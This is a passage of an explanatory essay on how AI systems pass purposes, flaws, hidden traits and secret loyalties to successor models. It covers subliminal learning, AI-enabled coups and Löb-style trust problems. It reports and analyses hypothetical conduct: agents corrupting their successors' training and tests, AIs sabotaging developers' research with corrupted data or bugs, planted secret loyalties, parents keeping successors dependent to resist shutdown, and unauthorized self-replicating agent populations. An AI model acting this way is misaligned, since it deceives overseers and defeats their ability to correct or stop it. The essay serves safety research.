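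This case fits the exception in the argument, because the parent does the work that people used to do and so provides the substitute. It is therefore not a counterexample to inheritance, even though the parent needed human work and the child does not. Prakash and Mathewson knew of no such system in 2020, but thought one might appear in the near future, at least if the child was simpler than its parent. They excluded automated machine learning, in which one learning system builds another, because it still used data that people had generated.

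Prakash and Mathewson define self-sufficiency mainly by origin, and their definition looks back only one generation. If an AI agent writes all the training text for a new model, designs the model and trains it without human help, the new model could count as self-sufficient even if it runs in a company's data centre and stops the moment the company turns it off. By contrast, they hold that a scheduling assistant that people helped to develop could never qualify, even if it later learned to operate entirely on its own. The definition is useful for their purpose, which was to draw attention to human work in AI development, but it can't show whether anyone can stop a system.

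### Machines that reproduce through people

A lineage can also multiply while keeping all its needs, if people are willing to meet them. Samuel Butler's *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, described machinery as a new kingdom of life that reproduced with human help. Butler observed that machines already helped to make machines, but that until they developed reproductive organs of their own, they were "entirely dependent upon man" for the survival of their species. He thought that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, because people built more of the machines that served them well.

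The letter is playful, but this part describes commercial AI quite accurately. When customers pay for a model, the company runs more instances of it and trains successors, so the lineage grows even though no model in it has ever copied itself. The lineage depends completely on people, but this does not slow its growth as long as people want what it offers.

Butler also noticed that the need goes both ways. If humanity disappeared, the machines would be at least as badly off as people would be without their animals. Meanwhile, more people were spending their lives tending machines and coming to rely on them. A supplier who relies on the machines can still physically withhold what they need, but may be unable to bear the consequences. For example, a hospital that runs on an AI system could cut the system's power at any time, but would risk harming its patients. Butler called for people to destroy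 every machine at once. He wrote that if they said this was impossible, it would prove that their servitude had already begun.

He is less consistent about whether machines will go on needing people. He expects them to treat humans kindly because they depend on people to exist and will always need people to make new ones. A few lines later he allows that machines may one day develop the organs to reproduce by themselves, and that people will help them do so out of self-interest. If that happened, his reason for expecting kindness would no longer hold.

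## What else passes from parent to successor

If machines ever stopped needing people, their behaviour would depend on the purposes their builders had given them, and on whether their successors kept those purposes. A parent system could also pass on unnoticed flaws or a loyalty to particular people.

### Purposes that outlast the parent

A system can serve a purpose well and still build successors that do not. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call a purpose "heritable" only if the system's own actions and the combined actions of all its descendants both serve it. They compare this to a corporation that sets up subsidiaries. If a subsidiary turns against the corporation's mission, or sets up further companies that do, the mission was not fully heritable, even if the corporation itself followed it faithfully.

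Human survival is the purpose that interests them most. An automated training system might do everything its developers ask and still produce a dangerous model. Such a system would lack human survival as a heritable purpose. They apply the same test to humanity as a maker. People build AI systems, so those systems are descendants of human civilisation, and if one of them wiped people out, civilisation would have failed the test.

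The definition depends on a clear meaning of "descendant". Critch and Krueger want the word to cover systems that a parent creates on purpose, that a person creates using the parent as a tool, or that arise by accident from the parent's actions. This breadth is sensible for safety, because a method that works for a broad class of descendants misses fewer dangerous ones. But if a chatbot's answers end up on the web and another company trains a model on them, the new model could count as the chatbot's descendant. Almost every recent model would then descend from almost every earlier one, and it would be very hard to prove anything about them all.

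A real AI system is part of the world it acts on, and it may be hard to say where the system ends and something it made begins. Theories of AI add to this difficulty because they usually assume that a system receives information through known sensors and acts through known outputs, which would put everything it makes plainly outside it. Critch and Krueger also doubt that people can reliably recognise a descendant, since a capable system might reproduce in ways nobody would identify as reproduction.

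*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) gives a precise test of inheritance in cellular automata, which are simulated grids of cells that change by fixed rules. The test is to change a region of the parent, rerun the simulation, and check whether the change can be identified from the offspring. The region is heritable if this works for at least half of all possible changes. Von Neumann's tape passes, but his constructor does not, because each new constructor comes from the tape. Researchers cannot rerun the internet to find a model's descendants this way, but they can change one trait in a parent model, keep everything else the same, and look for the trait in its successor.

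Critch and Krueger ask for two kinds of result. A possibility result would show how to build systems whose descendants reliably protect humanity. An impossibility result would show that this is too difficult or too risky, in which case developers should build systems that create no descendants. Building such systems requires a workable definition of "descendant", and AI companies are moving away from this option, since several now want AI to build its own successors.

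Some researchers have looked for possibility results in logic by studying a parent that approves a successor only after proving that the successor's reasoning is sound. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of the relevant kind cannot prove its own consistency. A parent that insisted on proof could therefore fully trust only successors that reasoned in a weaker system than its own, and each generation would be weaker than the last. According to Critch and Krueger, work by Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016 partly overcomes this problem, at least in the long-run limit. A method for making "protect humanity" last through the generations would probably work for other purposes too, including harmful ones.

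Without such a method, a purpose probably lasts only while something tests for it. Hintze evolved tiny models into perfect controllers for a simple task, but found that any trait not under selection drifted. If each system chose its successor by coding scores alone, nothing in that process would keep a concern for human welfare from fading.

### A habit that spread through OpenAI's models

Flaws can pass between generations without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the company released GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent, and later models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures even more often.

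OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. While training that personality, the company had unknowingly given higher scores to answers with creature metaphors. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI then found many goblin mentions in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes the spread to a loop in which a model picks up a habit, the company reuses some of the model's output as training examples, and the next model picks up the habit more strongly.

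The company removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. A filter could detect this flaw because it appeared in the text as specific words, such as "goblin". But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. A successor can therefore inherit a flaw that its makers discover only after they have begun to build it.

### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could acquire a trait from text that contained no visible trace of it. They called this subliminal learning. It occurs in distillation, in which a student model is trained on the output of a teacher model. Companies often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models.

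Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B:

1. The researchers told the teacher that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and the marks between them, and kept 10,000 examples.
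3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these examples, without telling it about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

The student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training and in up to 50.4 per cent afterwards. The figure reached 97.9 per cent when the researchers introduced the student as ChatGPT in both training and testing.

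The effect extends beyond animal preferences and number data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have also seen it with computer code and written reasoning. Cloud and colleagues found that students could acquire misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour their developers don't intend. Rewording the data doesn't reliably prevent the transfer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which the trait survived faithful paraphrasing and even passed through text that contradicted it.

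*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a variant of subliminal learning in which a model with the trait scores existing examples, and researchers train the student on the ones that best agree with that model. An AI system might therefore pass on a trait just by sorting training data, even if it writes none of it.

### Why a shared starting point matters

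The effect appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same base model, the trained model that developers adapt into more specialised versions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* notes that it does not appear when they come from different base models.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, put it, one small enough step of training on any of the teacher's output must move the student's weights toward the teacher's. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the student has the original weights and the teacher's differ from them by a small amount d. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any given input, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jd. A step of ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts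 the weights to shrink that difference, moves the student by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The movement in the teacher's direction is

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²,

and a square is never negative. The step therefore cannot lead away from the teacher, whether the input is about wolves or random numbers. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different table, the square would disappear, and the step could lead anywhere.

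The theorem covers a single small training step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found that the pull toward the teacher's trait persisted over many steps, although the experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The theorem also does not show how far the student moves. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, failed to pass on the trait in language models because very large adjustments to a few weights drowned out the signal. The trait was passed on when they used a training method that evens out those adjustments, as most developers do.

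Blank and colleagues also found that telling a teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that training a student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student in nearly the same direction. When they removed the shift while the teacher was writing the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. They could also predict which of 16 animal preferences a student would acquire by testing how well adding each shift directly produced the preference. The same idea has a different direction in another model, which would explain why the trait seldom passes between unrelated models.

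### How worrying the effect is

Subliminal learning is easily disrupted. In Nief and colleagues' tests, a student that had reached 50.4 per cent fell to 12.9 per cent when they removed the standard introduction that had accompanied every training example. A preference for dolphins never passed to the student. The effect also depended on the fine-tuning method. They used LoRA, which needs less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. The effect was weak when the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights instead. Blank and colleagues likewise saw subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training.

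This is good evidence that hidden transfer is not automatic. It is consistent with the theorem, because a student can move slightly toward its teacher without noticeably changing its behaviour. A company that adjusts all the weights may face less risk of hidden transfer. But these tests used small models, and Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through a service whose methods OpenAI does not publish.

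The effect's fragility also makes it harder to rule out. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, points out that an unwanted trait might stay hidden until something triggers it, or appear in one student model but not another. Finding no unwanted trait in one student therefore doesn't show that the data is safe for the next. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher's trait can lead to related traits in the student, so testing only for the teacher's exact trait could miss what the student acquired.

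Most proposed defences require the developer to know which trait to look for. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, for example, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) limit how far training can move a student in the direction of a known trait. Egan and colleagues tried to find an unknown trait by fine-tuning the same base model separately on several kinds of data from one teacher and comparing the changes to its weights. Changes that reflect skills should vary with the data, because code and conversation require different abilities, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear about equally each time.

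Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trait's share of the change in four runs is 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, while a skill's share is 2, 2, 10 and 10. The skill has the larger average, 6 compared with 1, but dividing each average by its variance gives 1/0.01 = 100 for the trait and 6/16 ≈ 0.4 for the skill, so the trait stands out. Developers can then exaggerate that direction, see what the model starts talking about, and remove the direction. The method recovered animal preferences that the researchers had not labelled for it, and removing them had almost no effect on the students' performance. However, the calculation always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. The method could also fail if a trait were closely connected to the skills.

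All these experiments follow a trait for only one generation. Whether it would last for many more probably depends on whether anything renews it. If each generation had an 80 per cent chance of passing the trait on and nothing brought it back once lost, it would survive five generations about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "misalignment cycle" that could renew misalignment in each generation of AI systems. A misaligned agent that helps with AI development influences its successor's training so that the successor is misaligned too, and interferes with the tests that would reveal this. The successor is more capable and does the same. Nobody has observed this hypothetical cycle, but some of its conditions are partly in place. AI agents at the leading companies already generate and filter training data.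 Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Standard tests also recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's released models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. However, people still make the most consequential decisions, including whether to release a model.

### One weakness in every copy

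Exact copies share every flaw of their parent, even if the parent teaches them nothing. If an attacker finds a message that makes one copy ignore its instructions, the message will probably work on every other copy with the same scaffold. To deceive a thousand human employees, an attacker would have to find something that works on each of them.

Suppose a company runs ten agents, and a certain attack has a 5 per cent chance of working on any given model. If the agents are copies of one model, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten fail together. If they are ten models whose weaknesses are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion. But the chance that at least one fails rises to

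1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The average number of failures is half an agent in both cases. Variety therefore helps when the remaining agents can make up for a failure. For example, three independent models with the same 5 per cent failure rate that decide by majority vote would be wrong only about 0.7 per cent of the time. Variety makes things worse when a single failure can cause the harm, for instance when every agent holds the password to the same database.

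Real models are often not fully independent of each other. Many learned from similar text, and two versions fine-tuned from the same base model keep most of the same weights. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up hidden traits by training on another model's output, is another reason to use separate base models, because these traits pass far less readily between them. But separate models are expensive, so a company that wants ten agents will usually run ten copies of one model.

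Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply the same reasoning to governments in *AI-Enabled Coups*. If a country's ministries and armed forces all used AI from one developer, that developer's systems would become a single point of failure. The paper's main concern is weaknesses that someone has deliberately built into those systems.

### Loyalty to a few people

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally made it advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper, proposes this definition and calls the beneficiary the principal, which could be a foreign government or an executive at an AI company. One maker, or someone who has gained influence over that maker, then holds power over the system while everyone else believes it serves them.

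Davidson and colleagues argue that such a loyalty could spread down a lineage:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI development at a company, so few people see how it builds its models.
2. Someone with authority there, most likely a senior executive, has those systems make the next generation secretly loyal.
3. That generation makes the one after it loyal as well, and so on.
4. Governments and armed forces adopt a later generation without knowing about the loyalty, and its principal uses it to seize power.

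The first step is partly under way. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, but people still direct the work overall.

There is small-scale evidence for the second step. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Researchers have since trained loyalties into open-weight models, and in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question a model and study its answers mostly missed them. However, the researchers had complete control over the training, and an executive surrounded by colleagues would not. The loyalties were also narrow. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes this kind from the kind a coup would probably need, where a model uses its own judgement to serve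 its principal in any situation.

The third step is conjecture, since no published experiment appears to show a loyal model deliberately making its successor loyal, let alone over several generations. Subliminal learning shows that a trait can pass through data that looks harmless, but mainly for simple preferences and over one generation. OpenAI's goblins lasted through several generations, but they were easy to see. Davidson and colleagues argue that passing on a loyalty should be much easier than introducing it, since the systems doing the work would already be loyal and would help. That is plausible if nobody else is watching, but they acknowledge that people still overseeing development could detect it.

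A loyalty might also change as it is passed down. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 essay, considers a model trained to favour one dictator that instead learns to favour authoritarian governments everywhere, which would expose the scheme. The essay finds little evidence that this would stop an attacker, because the loyalties researchers have planted so far behaved as intended. But those tests covered single models, and small errors could add up over a long lineage.

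The last step is conjecture too, and depends on AI systems far more capable than today's and on what governments choose to buy.

### Audits and independent builders

Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors examine a model's training data and training code as well as the model itself. Training data may reveal a loyalty that conversation with the model does not. An audit could still fail if the company withheld access, or if its AI systems were much more capable than the auditors'.

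The essay argues that a secret loyalty should be easier to find than accidental misalignment, because every loyalty has a beneficiary. It estimates that there are about 25 principals of greatest concern, or between 500 and 2,000 including every insider with access to the companies' training systems. Auditors could test for loyalty to each of them, but nobody can list all the ways a model might be misaligned. If investigators trace a loyalty to the person responsible, the company can remove that person and retrain the model, whereas retraining an accidentally misaligned model might produce the same misalignment again.

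Models from different companies are also unlikely to all share the same loyalty, since one person would have to infiltrate every company. A government that suspected one model could give the same work to models from two other companies and compare the results. This is less useful against misalignment, which could affect every company's models if the underlying problem is hard to solve. It also requires the companies to build their models independently. If two companies fine-tune the same open-weight base model, a loyalty already in that model could affect both of their models.

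According to the essay, one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the others, leaving no comparable model to check its work. Davidson and colleagues share this worry and advise governments not to put all advanced AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. They also want armed forces to buy AI systems from several providers, so that one hidden loyalty would reach only some of them. That would help only if the unaffected forces could step in. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

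## Why a machine might keep its successors dependent on itself

An executive who secretly made one AI system loyal would need it to make the next one loyal too. A parent machine with goals of its own would face a similar problem. It would have to decide whether to build a successor that might be more capable than itself and have different goals, without first seeing how that successor behaves. Most work on this decision is theoretical, and much of it is mathematical.

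### What a parent cannot prove

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents that approve building other agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals. They called these agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. In the most direct version of the model, an agent acts only if it can prove that the action serves its goal. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, poses a problem for that version.

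Suppose a parent runs a chemical plant and must never let a tank overflow. It opens a valve only after proving from a fixed set of axioms that doing so is safe, and it wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. It might reason like this:

1. The successor will open a valve only if it has proved from the same axioms that this is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the parent must therefore prove, "If our axioms prove that opening this valve is safe, then it is safe."
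3. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove that sentence only if it can already prove directly that opening the valve is safe.

So the parent would have to check in advance every action the successor might take. But then the parent would gain little from a successor that can work out things the parent cannot.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a set of axioms that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Let P stand for "opening this valve is safe", and suppose the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P". Add the assumption that P is false. The enlarged set proves that the original axioms do not prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because the enlarged set would contain a contradiction only if the original axioms proved P. By Gödel's result, the enlarged set does contain a contradiction, so the original axioms prove P.

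The successor may still be safe, and a person who trusts the axioms could see that. But the parent cannot prove this from those axioms, and it would have the same trouble approving its own future decisions.

The remaining option, a successor with weaker axioms, works for only a limited number of generations. In a simple example, level 0 is a basic set of axioms, and each higher level adds the statement that everything the level below proves is true. A parent at level 5 can approve a successor at level 4, which can approve one at level 3. After five generations the lineage is at level 0 and can approve no more successors this way.

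### Probability instead of proof

A parent machine might settle for being nearly sure that it can trust its successor. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). This removes the obstacle the theorem poses, but it does not show that such an agent would have good reason to trust its successor.

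To judge a successor, the agent needs sensible probabilities for mathematical claims it has not had time to settle, including claims about its own calculations. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a method for assigning them, called logical induction. The usual standard for rational beliefs is that no bookmaker could offer the agent a set of bets that it would accept and be certain to lose money on. That is too strict for an agent with limited time to think, because a bookmaker who had done more of the arithmetic could always take its money. Logical induction requires only that the agent be hard to exploit, given the complexity of the bookmaker's strategy and the computing it takes. The resulting beliefs behave well in many respects, including when the agent reasons about itself.

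An agent also needs a rule for turning beliefs into decisions. Demski and colleagues study one called updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Logical induction doesn't yet work well with this rule. The agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, so a commitment based on them may be bad. The rule also needs the probability that the agent is in a particular state of belief, which logical induction doesn't provide. At any given time, it assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of the sentences it covers. Demski and colleagues suggest repairs, but only as conjectures.

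The paper does prove, in a simpler setting, that an agent following the rule never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent needs to know only how it will choose later, not what it will do, so the proof doesn't require it to check every action in advance. But the assumptions are strong. Each modification can change only one of the agent's responses and cannot set off further modifications. The agent must also judge how good a later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which the paper compares to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorem is also about an agent's trust in its own later decisions, and a parent training a new and more capable model would need much more than that.

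### A parent that knows its child's code

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, found a related limit on machines that build other machines alone. He calls a machine truthful if everything it knows is true. If a truthful machine creates another truthful machine, and knows both the child's code and that the child is truthful, then the parent must be more intelligent than the child on a certain measure of intelligence. He assumes that a machine working without help will know the code of whatever it creates, and that the machines know every logical consequence of what they know, an idealisation he compares to the frictionless planes of physics.

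The measure uses a ladder of computer programs. A program that prints nothing has the value 0. A program that prints only that program has the value 1, one that prints only the value-1 program has the value 2, and so on. A program that prints all of these, one after another without end, has the value ω, the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals are numbers that extend the sequence 0, 1, 2, … beyond the finite numbers. In general, a program belongs to the ladder if everything it prints does, and its value is the smallest ordinal above the values of everything it prints. A machine's score is the smallest ordinal above the values of all the programs it knows to be on the ladder.

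The proof has four steps:

1. The parent knows the child's code, so it can write a program, P, that lists every ladder program the child would name if told to go on naming them forever. It doesn't have to run the child to do this.
2. The parent knows that the child is truthful, so it knows that everything P lists is on the ladder. P is therefore on the ladder too.
3. P's value is the smallest ordinal above everything on the child's list, which is the child's score.
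4. The parent knows that P is on the ladder, so the parent's score is higher than P's value and therefore higher than the child's.

A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever. A parent with a score of ω + 1 might have a child at ω and a grandchild at a million, but after that the line could continue for at most a million more generations. A line of truthful machines must therefore end if each one creates the next alone and with full knowledge of it. Choosing the child's design at random doesn't prevent this, because if the parent knows that the child will be truthful whichever design comes up, every possible child scores below the parent.

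Two machines can avoid this conclusion by writing a child together, with each keeping its part of the code secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the child, but neither knows the whole code, so neither can write P. The theorem then doesn't require the child to score below its parents. But if one machine created both parents alone and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child would score below that grandparent.

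This result doesn't predict that real machine-built successors will get worse. As Alexander notes, a child could be faster and better at practical problems than its parent even with a lower score. Real language models also get facts wrong and miss many consequences of the facts they have learned. A parent that trained a new model might have the whole weight file without knowing whether the model was truthful, in which case the theorem would not apply.

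The result does mean that an ideal machine working alone cannot be certain that a child scoring higher than itself is truthful. It cannot even be certain that an exact copy is truthful, because it would then know the same about itself, and a version of Gödel's theorem rules that out for a machine that knows its own code.

The theorem also points to an unusual kind of dependence, since someone could stop a lineage that needs outside collaborators by withholding them. Alexander suggests that people worried about losing control might limit the variety of advanced AI systems, and that if they built only one, the theorem would constrain how far it could reproduce. But this limit would apply only to machines that require certainty, and the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on coding tests instead.

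### Salib's argument against self-improvement

Even a parent that did not insist on proof might decide against building a successor. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), he takes the usual reasons for people to fear advanced AI and applies them to an AI considering whether to build a better one. When he writes that an AI "fears" something, he means only that it would act as if it did. His argument has five main premises:

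1. A highly capable system can have almost any goal.
2. Whatever its goal, it will usually benefit from staying in operation and gaining resources and power. A successor with a different goal is therefore a threat to its parent.
3. Aligning a successor, which here means getting it to pursue its parent's goals, is about as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for people.
4. An AI that could improve itself would probably understand this danger.
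5. AI systems that understood it could cooperate to prevent improvement.

He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts of AI risk assume, even once it is technically possible.

The third premise needs the most defence, because an AI could apparently copy its goal into its successor. Salib imagines an AI that developers trained by rewarding it for each paper clip it made. If this AI trains a successor by rewarding it only for the clips the successor makes, the two will compete for the same metal. The parent could instead connect both systems to one shared reward. But the goals a system learns in training can differ from the reward used to train it. The parent might have learned to value bending metal, while the successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The parent would then consider the successor a failure, even though it makes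 more paper clips.

Salib cites an experiment that produced this kind of mismatch. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A parent would have to find its actual goals among billions of weights to pass them on, which is also one of the main difficulties people face.

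Making an exact copy avoids retraining, but the copy could still be a rival. If the parent's goal is to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself, the copy will aim to do the bending instead. Salib acknowledges that faster hardware carries less risk, but argues that building it might take large projects that people would notice, and that an AI running much faster could develop different priorities.

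His case for the fourth premise is that AI will gain three abilities in order of difficulty. He expects it to recognise the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and finally learn to align its successors. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI should therefore recognise the danger by the time it can improve itself, and wait to do so until it has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

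The fifth premise is more speculative. AI systems might be able to cooperate by showing each other their code, and exact copies could predict each other's choices. There might also be only a few systems capable of self-improvement at first. Salib adds that they might hold back human researchers too, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. They would have a further reason to do this because people usually stop running old models once they have better ones. He thinks such sabotage could prevent people from building something catastrophic. That is not very reassuring, though, because an AI that secretly sabotages its developers' work is already partly out of their control.

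### Reasons a parent might build anyway

Salib argues that an AI capable of deliberately improving itself could also recognise the danger, because deliberate self-improvement takes at least as much understanding. This is plausible for a system that decides for itself to improve, but most of today's systems do not make that decision. For example, the researchers' program made the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their code. Salib's argument does not cover narrow systems that people use to improve AI, though he regards them as a serious danger.

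An AI might also solve alignment for itself, and then it would have no reason to stop. Salib answers that if alignment were easy enough for this to be likely, people would probably solve it too. But an AI that could run thousands of experiments at once might solve it before people do. It might also not need a complete solution. It could make one small change to a copy of itself, test the copy on an isolated machine and delete it if its behaviour changed in unwanted ways. The tests could miss something, but the AI might accept a small risk for a large gain.

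The parent might also treat its successor as a later version of itself, much as people think of themselves in old age. Salib thinks identity is irrelevant, because what matters to the parent is whether its goals survive. If they did, he concedes, it might gladly accept being replaced. That seems right for an AI with goals it wants to preserve. But an AI that did not care what its successors pursued would have no such reason to hold back, and training might produce systems like that.

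Finally, people might order the parent to build a successor, or build one themselves. A company can start a training run whatever its current model prefers. The parent's reluctance would then matter only if it could refuse or interfere. Salib accepts that people could push AI beyond human level without help from self-improving systems. This objection is probably the most important one for now, because people still decide which models to build.

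### Building a successor and keeping a hold on it

Salib mainly considers whether a parent would build a successor at all. A parent could also build one but withhold something it needs. For example, the parent might pay for the successor's server one day at a time, or keep the only key that unlocks the successor's weights when the successor restarts. It might also build helpers that cannot copy themselves and that stop when their task is done. The idea that a parent might withhold something is an inference from the arguments above, and no published experiment appears to show a machine doing so because it distrusted its successor.

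Some invented numbers show why this could be attractive. Suppose a successor is worth 10 units to the parent if it shares the parent's goals and costs the parent 100 if it does not. The parent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it does not. Building the successor is then worth, on average,

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12,

so the parent should not build it. Now suppose that by withholding an input, the parent could stop a bad successor before it did any harm nine times out of ten, and that the arrangement costs 1 unit. The value becomes

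0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 5,

and building is worthwhile. With these numbers, it remains worthwhile as long as the parent could stop a bad successor more than 65 per cent of the time.

If this is right, it weakens Salib's conclusion, because a parent might build a successor it would otherwise have refrained from building. But the abilities that make a successor worth building may also make it harder for the parent to stop. The successor might open its own account, break into another server, or persuade the parent to keep paying.

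A dependent successor also has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, since the parent could cut it off. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would do once independent. The parent might never become confident enough to end the dependence, and a precaution meant for the first few weeks could become permanent.

A successor could also end up dependent on its parent even if the parent does not distrust it. An agent may start a successor on its own cloud account only because that is easiest.

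Like a parent machine, human developers cannot verify everything a new model will do, so they test it, monitor it and often keep its weights on servers they control. Demski and colleagues apply the same theory to an AI system's trust in its successor and to people's trust in an AI system. But a company has to answer to courts, regulators and customers for how it uses its control, while a parent machine would answer only to the people who controlled it, if anyone did.

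### Whether people keep any control

Switching off a parent stops its successors only if they regularly need something from it. Suppose an agent on a company's server has started 20 successors on rented machines elsewhere. If the agent pays for the machines each day, the company can stop all 20 within about a day by switching the agent off. But if the agent has paid for a year in advance and holds the only passwords for shutting the successors down, switching it off leaves all 20 running. To stop them, the company would have to get the passwords before switching the agent off or ask the machines' owners for help, and it might not know who the owners are.

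Daily payments also have a drawback. If customers rely on the 20 successors, the company may hesitate to switch off a misbehaving parent because the successors' services would all stop too. A parent that resisted shutdown could make itself harder to switch off by keeping useful successors dependent on it.

People's control over the successors also depends on whether the parent cooperates. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it does not interfere when people try to correct it or shut it down. Demski and colleagues describe this as the AI system's trust in people. If the parent is corrigible, its developers can tell it which successors to cut off, but otherwise it could use its successors' dependence for its own purposes, or for those of someone to whom it is secretly loyal.

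A corrigible parent may not pass its corrigibility on to its successors. They might obey the parent only because it controls their servers, and ignore instructions from anyone else. If the parent failed, its developers would need another way to stop the successors, such as access to the servers or the power supply.

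## Whether a growing population of copies can be stopped

A company that knows where a parent's successors are running can switch them off one at a time, but this works only if people remove copies faster than new ones start. A single successful copy, or even a chain of three, does not show that a population would grow, because growth requires new copies to start faster than existing ones stop. A copy may stop because the owner of a hijacked machine notices and wipes it, or because an account runs out of money.

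### Additions and losses

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) apply an ecological equation for animal populations to AI agents that spread without permission. They count an AI system as a member of the population only if it is running and can help add more members. A weight file stored on a stolen server does not count, and an agent with a dozen subagents that act as one system counts once. Members can also recruit agents that somebody else started, so new members need not be copies.

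The simplest version of the model has five quantities:

- N is the number of members.
- q is the chance that one member's attempt to add others succeeds.
- κ is the average number of members that a successful attempt adds.
- τ is the average length of an attempt.
- μ is the fraction of members that the population loses during that time.

In each period τ, the N members together add κqN new ones on average and lose μN. The population therefore changes at the rate given by

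τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ),

and it grows only if q is greater than μ/κ.

Suppose each copy makes one attempt a week, each success adds one copy, and 30 per cent of copies disappear each week. The threshold is q = 0.3. If 40 per cent of attempts succeed, 100 copies gain about 40 and lose about 30 in the first week, and the population doubles roughly every seven weeks. If only 20 per cent succeed, the population halves roughly every seven weeks. The starting number does not affect whether the population grows or shrinks, because the percentage rate is the same for ten thousand copies as for a hundred.

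The equation describes averages, but a small population can die out by chance even when the average is growing. If copies start and stop independently and one at a time, a line that starts from one copy at the 40 per cent success rate has a 75 per cent chance of dying out (0.3/0.4). For a line that starts from ten copies, the chance is about 6 per cent (0.75¹⁰).

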